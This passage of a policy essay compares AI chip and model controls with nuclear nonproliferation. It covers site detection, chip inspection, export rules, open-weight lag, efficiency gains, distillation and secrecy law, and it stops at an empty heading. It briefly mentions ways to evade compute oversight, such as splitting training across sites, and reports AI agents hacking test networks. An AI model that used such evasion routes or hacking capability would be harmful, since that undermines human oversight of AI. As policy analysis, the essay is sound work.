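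### What the site looks like from outside

A site with 160,000 chips would be hard to miss. Sastry and colleagues give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, so the site's 20,000 servers would draw about 204 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. That is enough electricity for well over 100,000 American homes. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, though there are surely more now.

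Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, so the site needs a large cooling plant, which a satellite can photograph. The heat itself may also show up in infrared images. The owner has to arrange a grid connection and building permits, and buy the chips from one of very few possible suppliers. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, the order would come to $4 billion.

A developer could make the site less conspicuous. Stretching the run to a year would cut the servers' power draw to about 50 megawatts. Splitting the run among ten sites instead would leave about 20 megawatts at each, but the chips have to exchange data constantly, which is harder over long distances. Sastry and colleagues warn that large-scale detection would become less reliable if developers learned to train across many sites. They also mention hiding data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings, but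 knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

AI chips are harder to detect in transit than uranium or plutonium. Those metals are radioactive, so customs officers can find them with detectors at ports and border crossings, but chips are not. A government could more easily spot 160,000 chips in operation than notice the first few thousand of them leaving the country.

### What an inspector could learn inside

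The IAEA can infer a good deal about a country's intentions from its nuclear material. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium with a few percent of uranium-235, while weapons designers want close to 90 percent, so finding the more enriched uranium at a civilian power plant would suggest a possible weapons program. An AI chip, by contrast, looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model, answering a customer's question or forecasting the weather.

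An inspector would need information about the software to find out what the chips are doing, and Baker can find no obvious nuclear precedent for this. Data-centre owners could monitor their customers' work and report it, but Sastry and colleagues point out that this would raise privacy concerns, and that most data centres handle AI alongside other work. They also cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that running finished models, rather than training new ones, accounts for 80 to 90 percent of AI computing. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run would therefore mostly see ordinary commercial use.

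The trade secrets in a uranium plant's records are mostly the plant's own, while a data centre's records could expose the private business of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The number of sites doesn't measure this large difference in reach.

Baker hopes that engineers can reduce this problem. He mainly suggests building a mechanism into the chip that keeps a tamper-evident log of its activity, so that inspectors can confirm that the owner obeyed the rules without reading anyone's data. Arms inspectors did something similar with simpler technology under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, when they counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Nobody had an equivalent for AI chips when Baker wrote, and his optimism depends on someone developing one that is secure and affordable.

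### Could anyone keep accounts of chips?

Tracking where chips are is easier than learning what they do. In a scheme Baker sketches, every advanced chip has a serial number that is hard to fake, and governments declare where each one is. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random, visit the data centre and ask the operator to show them those chips.

Inspectors need to check only a small random sample of chips to have a good chance of detecting a large diversion. Suppose a country has declared *N* chips and secretly moved *D* of them. A randomly chosen chip has a 1 − *D*/*N* chance of being where it should be, so the chance that *n* checks all miss the violation is about (1 − *D*/*N*)ⁿ. For a 90 percent chance of catching it, inspectors need about 2.3 × *N*/*D* checks. If 10,000 of 10 million chips are missing, that is about 2,300 checks.

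Baker tested the idea on an extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if 100,000 were missing, or 580,000 if 10,000 were missing. He estimates that the IAEA examines around 140,000 items a year in its stock checks and verifies another 25,000 seals. Even the extreme case would require only a few times the IAEA's present workload, and the realistic case would require far less.

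Random checks only work on declared chips, because inspectors can't find a batch missing if it was never in the accounts. Iraq used the same gap. Baker would address it by monitoring the fabs. During the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed about 30 monitors outside certain missile plants in the other country, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Similar teams could watch the few factories that make advanced chips. This would not account for chips already sold, so somebody would have to establish an opening balance for a product that companies have been reselling for years.

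If the scheme worked, it would be intrusive at a small number of sites. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, not all of which have advanced AI chips. One analyst believed the number of large data centres had doubled in five years. The IAEA already covers about 700 facilities, so if the institution only counted chips, it could cover about as many sites as nuclear safeguards do.

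### Export controls since 2022

No such accounts exist for AI chips. The United States has instead tried to control them through export licences. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences, most of which it intended to refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips, which put them just inside the limits. A year later the department rewrote the limits to cover those versions too.

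Since then the policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, just before companies had to comply. It also stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 rules, in April, but said in July that it would allow them again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. Amodei made his remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea that month.

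A president would be unlikely to license plutonium exports to a rival in return for a share of the revenue. Chips are different because they are an ordinary commercial product with an enormous market, and because people who worry about China disagree about what sales would do. Some want to deny Chinese developers compute, while others fear that a ban will push China to build its own chip industry sooner. AI Frontiers argues that export controls can only delay competitors from catching up, and that the policy question is how to use that time. Sastry and colleagues are much friendlier to controls, but they similarly say that controlling compute may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does.

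The smuggling to China that AI Frontiers mentions shortens the window further. Its scale is hard to establish because a licence covers only the sale of a chip, and nobody audits where the chip is a year later. To reach the bottom of Baker's range for a serious violation, smugglers would have to move 10,000 chips, or 1,250 eight-chip servers. That would take a large criminal operation, but it could split the chips into many small shipments that radiation detectors would not pick up.

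Some people want AI chips to report their own location. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding this feature through an update to firmware, the basic software built into the chip. In one possible method, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the trip there and back takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Texas is not in Shanghai.

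Hendrycks and colleagues regard the firmware as the easy part. They list enforcing export rules, reporting suspicious shipments to allies and verifying that owners have scrapped old chips among the "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones that no technical fix will settle. An owner might also disconnect a chip, and the missing reports would be suspicious but would not reveal where the chip had gone. Location reports are a mild intrusion compared with reading a customer's data, but they would let a government keep watch on privately owned machines for years after their sale, including machines abroad.

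### When the training run is over

Each nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of fissile material, so guarding the material limits how many bombs a country can build. Guarding chips does not limit how many copies can be made of a trained model. Sastry and colleagues, who favour the comparison with uranium, say that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. Knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one, but someone who has a copy of the weights does not need to train the model.

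Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Thirty-two chips would fit in four servers and draw about 41 kilowatts, roughly what a few dozen homes use. The training site in the example had 5,000 times the chips and power draw. The smaller setup would fit in a corner of an office building and show none of the signs that revealed the training site, such as a new substation or cooling plant.

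Defenders of chip controls reasonably reply that one copy of a model can do only a limited amount of work. A company needs thousands of chips to serve millions of users, and a criminal would need a large data centre to run a large number of AI hackers. Controlling chips would therefore limit the scale on which a thief could use a stolen model, even if it couldn't stop him from using it.

This limit could matter a great deal for an attack that requires thousands of copies of a model working at once. It would matter much less if one copy could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, because that person could then share the design without using any chips. Sastry and colleagues use the pathogen example to argue that regulators can't rely on watching only the largest or most sensitive uses of a model.

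Hendrycks and colleagues evidently don't think controlling chips is enough either. Besides chip tracking, they want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and AI companies to detect and block malicious users. Protecting weights means keeping a secret, and secrecy is the part of the nuclear system that Klaus Fuchs defeated. Protecting weights also does nothing about open-weight models. AI Frontiers argues that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, there is no small set of companies or hardware left to control.

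The reach of chip controls therefore depends on what officials are trying to prevent. To watch for new frontier training runs, they might need access to a few factories and hundreds of data centres. To stop people from running a model that had already escaped, they would have to look for groups of four servers, which could be in almost any office, university or rented rack. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, accept that some dangerous capabilities will eventually be available on hardware that nobody monitors, and use the time before then to build defences.

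## Measurements: how fast AI capability spreads once it exists

Control over chips can give a government more time, and how much depends on how quickly others can reproduce the leading developers' work. That took decades for nuclear weapons and takes months for AI by most measurements, although the AI measurements count something different.

Kennedy's 1963 forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states was based on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. McNamara named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China (1964) and Israel (1967) had them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a nuclear weapon.

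The world had six nuclear-armed states in 1973, including the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952) and France (1960). India became the seventh with its test, and only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have joined since. Ten states have built the bomb in about eighty years, and nine still have it.

### Why the bomb spread slowly

McNamara's list was a decent guide to which countries could build a bomb, but it poorly predicted which of them would. Many people at the time assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Robichaud's main explanation for what happened instead is that most governments weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided not to build one.

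Other governments influenced that decision. Washington and Moscow offered to protect allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, which made having their own bomb less useful. After India's test, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment to sell only under international inspection, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Sanctions and Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria made trying to build one riskier. Robichaud thinks a norm may have mattered most: nearly every country has signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most see little value in the weapons.

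It's hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, because they affected the same countries at the same time. But scarce material can't be the whole explanation, because Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian programme and hasn't built a bomb. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build one as a hedge.

The usual nuclear figure counts states that have weapons, while the AI figures below measure how soon a capability becomes available to anyone who wants it. A fairer nuclear counterpart would be the number of states that could build a bomb, which rose much faster. Restraint by most AI developers also achieves much less than restraint by most states did, because a single developer that publishes its weights makes the capability available to anyone who has suitable chips. When Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, there was one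 fewer country with the bomb, and a neighbour that went ahead would not have supplied everyone else.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the spread of AI by the lag of open-weight models, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of a downloadable model that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines scores from many standard tests into one index of capability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

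The "not clearly better" test is generous to open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

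Epoch gives two reasons why even six months might be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because developers tune them more for the public ones. Companies also sometimes don't release their best models, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead those models are.

The newest measurement is from December 3, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the result depends partly on the date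 of the measurement.

A high test score also doesn't mean that a model is useful. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it. They think the open models of summer 2026, by contrast, can do many of the programming jobs that businesses pay Anthropic for.

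The lag may be about to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how American officials tightened the rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly delayed its releases as a result. The article projects that the lag could grow to nine months, though Raschka's later figure for Kimi doesn't show this yet. If the projection proves right, it would be good evidence that chip controls affect how fast AI spreads, though they would add only a few months to the lag.

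### The lag on hacking

The lag in abilities that worry security officials can be longer or shorter than the average across many subjects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in one such ability, attacking computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

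AISI's researchers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The researchers also tested the models on simulated company networks. The best-known of these requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

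Other tests give similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an Epoch index devoted to hacking. Lyptus Research compared models with ten security professionals on 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

These figures describe models that had already matched earlier advances, so we can't use them to predict how soon an open model will match the largest recent ones. AISI saw exceptional jumps in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 stalled around a third of the way through. British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's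 Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A capability spreads further when it becomes cheaper. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 with similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about $15 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months apart, and the prices were $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

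That is a 45-fold drop in five months, but it doesn't establish a trend. Tasks that both models always solve are the easier ones. On the simulated networks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was much cheaper than Opus 4.5 but also did worse, so the two prices there were not for the same capability. Prices also include profit margins, which companies can cut without any technical progress.

Small models have also improved. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, compares two models of about the same size on a test of school arithmetic problems. Meta's Llama scored about 15 percent in July 2023, and IBM's Granite scored 93 percent in May 2026. Size largely determines how much computing power a model needs to run, so similar hardware now produces far better results. The test is old, though, and some of its questions may have been in the training data.

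The cost of training matters more for chip controls. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If it improves 3x in a year, a developer can reproduce last year's model with a third of the compute.

Published estimates suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 each year. Anson Ho and colleagues reached the low figure in 2024 by studying how well language models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Aaron Scher reached the high figure in 2025 by looking at how little training compute later models needed to match earlier models' scores.

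Epoch's data on individual models help explain why the estimates differ so much. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

- **DeepSeek-V3** came out 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute. That works out at roughly 3x a year, and it understates the progress because DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher on Epoch's index.
- **Gemma 2 9B**, a small Google model, came out 15 months after GPT-4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. It scored 2 points below the weaker of GPT-4's two 2023 versions. That is roughly 20x a year, but Google trained Gemma partly on the outputs of a larger model, and the total leaves out the compute that went into that model.

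DeepSeek's improvement is a better guide than Gemma's to what someone starting from scratch could expect, because Gemma's developer already had a better model to learn from. But Gemma's higher figure may be more relevant to a government trying to stop a capability from spreading, because the better models exist and other developers can learn from them too.

### What happens to the 160,000 chips

The number of chips needed to reach a given capability depends heavily on this rate. If a training run needs 160,000 chips for 90 days and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a 90-day run on the same type of chip needs 160,000 ÷ *g*ᵗ chips to reach the same capability.

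| Yearly gain | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Server power after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 53,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 7.6 megawatts |
| 6x | 27,000 | 4,400 | 740 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 16x | 10,000 | 625 | 39 | 50 kilowatts |

A site with 6,000 chips would still be a large data centre that officials could register. A site with 740 chips could belong to a university or a medium-sized company. Thirty-nine chips would fit in five servers and cost about $1 million at the earlier price of $25,000 each. To control that capability, inspectors would have to search for training runs in the same offices and rented racks as for a stolen model.

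Something like this may already have happened once. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, the same amount as the run in the example. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, the number of chips needed fell from 160,000 to about 1,900. But Epoch calls its Grok figure speculative, and xAI probably used much more compute than the score required. Treating the two models as a trend would imply that efficiency improves several thousandfold a year, which nobody believes.

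The table is only a rough guide. At 60x a year, the formula implies that the whole run would need less than one chip after three years. Progress must reach a limit before then, since a model needs enough room to store its knowledge, and nobody knows where that limit is for a dangerous capability. Some methods save compute only in very large runs, so small developers can't take full advantage of them. Part of the measured progress comes from tuning models for tests, and part from copying stronger models, which those models' owners are trying to prevent. The formula also leaves out a developer's need for data, skilled staff and compute for failed experiments.

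On the other hand, the table doesn't account for chips getting faster. A chip that is twice as fast halves every number in it. Even in the slowest row, the example goes from needing one of the world's largest sites to needing an ordinary data centre in three years.

### The computer export limits of the 1990s

The US government has dealt with a moving threshold before, when it restricted exports of high-performance computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 officials treated anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and by 1994 they had raised the threshold to 1,500. From 1996, American companies could sell computers without a licence to buyers in countries such as China and Russia, up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

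By 1999 an ordinary desktop computer for designers and video editors, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the military limit. The Clinton administration raised the limits that year, twice in 2000 and again in January 2001. A year later the Bush administration set the limit for these countries at 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times what civilian buyers had been allowed in 1996. Because the limits applied to individual machines, buyers could also get more computing power by linking many permitted computers together.

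Officials kept raising the limits because the alternative was to license the sale of office computers. That kept the controls narrow, but officials stopped controlling the machines they had originally wanted to keep from China and Russia. Officials setting a threshold for AI training would face the same choice. They could raise it as the frontier advances and watch only a few large sites, but they would lose track of older capabilities. To keep track of a fixed capability, they would have to lower the threshold and watch smaller and smaller sites. The export limits did slow access to the fastest machines for a while, which may be enough for a country that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

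### Distillation and theft

A developer can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, instead of discovering better methods itself. For example, it might put millions of questions to a rival's model, collect the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The weights never leave the rival's computers. Nuclear technology has no good equivalent, since a country can't make plutonium from the electricity it buys from a nuclear plant.

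Distillation is hard to stop because a developer doing it can look like an ordinary customer, or like thousands of customers using false names. It's also hard to measure. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of those companies deny it. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies. Neither the accusations nor the denials include an estimate of how much capability was transferred through distillation.

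The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. If American companies block their models from answering advanced hacking questions, a developer training on their outputs would have few good answers to learn from. Encouragingly, safeguards on a closed model would then also limit what others can copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into training the model to hack.

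American companies have begun to treat distillation as a security problem. Anthropic described new defences against it in October, and OpenAI fixed a flaw in its developer service that had made it easier, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*. Some precautions have drawbacks for everyone else. The leading companies don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. They have also asked Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation.

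Stealing the weights would be faster than distillation and would give the thief the complete model. The clearest public case is from 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers, and they soon spread across the internet. No comparable leak of a frontier company's best model is publicly known, but a state that stole one would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

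There are signs that a determined thief could get in. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug. Security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' software. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited a leak involving Mythos as evidence that Anthropic's security was not good enough for such a capable model. None of these reports describes a theft of model weights, but they suggest that the industry's security is still below that of wartime Los Alamos, which Soviet spies penetrated anyway.

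### How widely people use it

By the time officials decide that a capability is dangerous, many people may depend on the models that have it. Roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, according to *AI and International Security*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026).

Businesses have moved quickly to open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that gives customers access to many models. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled 4.5 percent of business use there in early 2025 and 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese site @IT. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models, so the share across all businesses is probably much lower. But the figures show how fast users can switch when a cheaper model is good enough. When the White House hinted at a ban on Chinese models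 that month, 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

Companies may still become less willing to publish their best work. Meta, which once released the leading American open-weight models, has moved to closed ones. Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, and developers generally are taking longer to release weights after announcing a model. The pace of spread depends partly on choice, as it does with nuclear weapons, but with AI a few companies with commercial motives make that choice.

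### Do defenders keep the better models?

Some people argue that the short lag is less alarming than it sounds. By the time a criminal can download a capable hacking model, they say, banks and software companies will have had months to use a better one to find and fix the flaws in their systems.

Open models stay about four months behind closed ones, and chip controls could maintain or widen that gap. But whatever a closed model could do in February is available to everyone by June, and it stays available. An advantage at the frontier helps when attackers and defenders compete directly. It helps less when the older capability is already enough to do serious harm.

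Hacking is the most favorable case for defenders, and their advantage there looks real. Lyptus found that the length of task a model can handle doubles about every 5.7 months, which is also the lag it measured between the best closed and open models. So defenders using the best closed model can handle tasks about twice as long as those attackers can handle with the best open one. The advantage was probably larger after the jumps in April. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and OpenAI gives vetted users access to hacking abilities that it blocks for the public.

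But defenders have to be able to use the better model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test. Hugging Face's staff asked closed frontier models for help, but the models' safeguards against hacking blocked the requests, so the company defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes this as evidence that open models help defenders, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

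Both have a point. Open models gave Hugging Face a defence it could not get from closed models, but few hospitals have staff with the same technical skill. A better model can find a flaw in hours, but a hospital may still take months to test the repair and install it on old equipment. A lead in AI helps even less against other dangers. If a model lets someone design a dangerous pathogen, defenders with a better model may design a vaccine sooner, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

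Robichaud is somewhat reassured that nuclear controls started out weak and became stronger over about three decades, as governments responded to shocks such as India's test. With a lag of three to nine months, dozens of generations of AI capability would become public in that time.

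## Statutes and court rulings: secrecy, publication and computer code

By most measurements, open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. A government that wants more time may try to control the publication of research papers, code and model weights, but American law makes this difficult. Officials can punish an employee who leaks a secret he promised to keep. However, an order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume violates the First Amendment. The government's strongest exception is for nuclear weapons, and no appeals court has decided whether it can bind a magazine or a private researcher.

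### The physicists' silence

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that fission had been discovered, and he took his worries to scientists at Columbia University, where Enrico Fermi had just arrived (*Scientists with a secret*, Physics Today, 1976). On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked physicists in England, France and America to discuss fission privately, and to publish nothing if splitting uranium turned out to release neutrons, which could sustain a chain reaction.

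Leading American and British physicists agreed that spring to withhold publication, but Joliot refused. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, he apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had already published an American letter submitted before everyone had joined the agreement. Physicists went on publishing for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, and open publication mostly stopped only then. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little open research was left to print.

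The silence may have greatly slowed Germany's work on a reactor. In 1940 Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided graphite wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this held Germany back.

It also unexpectedly drew Soviet attention. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that well-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a uranium bomb. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) cites the historian David Holloway for this account.

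AI developers already withhold some of their research for commercial reasons. In 2023, OpenAI did not disclose the size or training method of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. If developers began to publish less, a rival would therefore learn less from the missing papers than Flyorov did. But Szilard needed the agreement of only a few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, and a single refusal still delayed him by a year.

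### Information that is born secret

The Manhattan Project replaced the physicists' agreement with military security. Its information controls covered many employees of private companies, colleges and universities for the first time in American history, according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*.

Congress could have returned to open science after the war. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, gave priority to the free exchange of basic research and allowed limits only on technical methods. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 led McMahon's committee to give up trying to separate science from technique and to rename the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

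The committee also created Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version of the Act, this means all data concerning any of the following, except what the government has declassified:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of fissile material;
3. the use of fissile material to produce energy.

An official has to classify most government secrets, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it. This is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". The definition also doesn't mention who produced the information. On the government's reading, a physicist with no clearance or contract could create Restricted Data on his own, and could commit a crime by publishing it if he had reason to believe that it would help a foreign country.

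Because the definition was so broad, declassification took officials a great deal of work. The AEC inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in January 1947 and took more than a year to release any substantial amount. In August 1948 it opened most research in physics and biology, but not work on fission, reactors, uranium or plutonium.

### When companies produce the secrets

For most of the 1950s, nobody had to decide whether private work could be born secret, because companies with access to nuclear information had signed contracts or permits that bound them to the AEC's rules.

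The question became practical in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes an AEC warning that it would not be too difficult to hide a centrifuge plant making bomb material. Because much of the recent progress came from Western Europe, the secretary of state and the AEC's chairman began pressing for secrecy abroad as well, and the AEC didn't want to shut American companies out. In 1961 it extended its security rules to those companies' centrifuge work, even if they didn't want any government information.

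By 1964 the AEC's staff had drafted a wider rule on what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". It would have applied to people who had never been involved in a government nuclear programme. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted that Congress had given the AEC such a drastic power without saying so. The New York City Bar Association thought the Act gave "fragile support" for the rule, and that the rule would violate the First Amendment anyway. The AEC spent years narrowing the definitions, while its own staff complained that each narrower version let more information out. In January 1969 the commissioners were still unconvinced, and they never issued the rule.

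The AEC used contracts instead. A Michigan company, KMS Industries, began private research on setting off fusion reactions with lasers, work that could help in designing hydrogen bombs. The AEC signed a contract with the company that involved no payment but gave the agency a legal basis for controlling what the company disclosed.

The government has rarely classified private work since then. In 2001 it classified SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. The owners did not object, according to Secrecy News (2001). Under a rule from 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide to classify private work. The Federation of American Scientists at first thought that SILEX was the only case, then published a correction after current and former officials recalled KMS and another laser process. In the cases with a known outcome, the company cooperated,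 perhaps because it wanted the government as a customer or needed government permission to operate. These cases therefore offer little evidence of how a court would rule if a company challenged a classification decision.

### The H-bomb article

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, did fight back. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". An editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March and got a temporary order against publication the next day.

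On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin replaced this with a longer injunction. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. After reading the experts' statements, Warren disagreed, because he could not trace some of the article's concepts to any public source. He also thought that selecting and combining scattered facts took skill, so the article could reveal more than its sources did.

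He didn't believe that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from a magazine article, because building one takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country from "blind alleys", and that a few years could matter a great deal with a weapon of this kind.

The magazine's best precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren pointed out that the history was between three and twenty years old, and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. Congress had also passed a law specifically on nuclear information. Warren compared the article to reports of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government might stop the press from printing.

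Finally, he weighed the two mistakes he could make. A later court could correct an order that wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Warren compared the worst outcomes on each side but never estimated how much the article raised the chance of nuclear war. That reasoning would justify censoring almost anything even remotely connected with a large enough disaster. A government lawyer could easily reuse it for AI, since the heads of AI companies say their technology might kill a great many people. Warren also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without the Atomic Energy Act, and that conclusion would help a government with no equivalent law for AI. But he was a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

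No higher court has ruled on whether the injunction was justified. The same court's later opinion records that the magazine asked for the injunction to be lifted, arguing that three key ideas were already public. The government dropped the case after other newspapers printed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Morland's article came out in November 1979. Under a 1980 settlement, the government released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers and promised not to prosecute anyone. The magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000.

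### The NSA and the cryptographers

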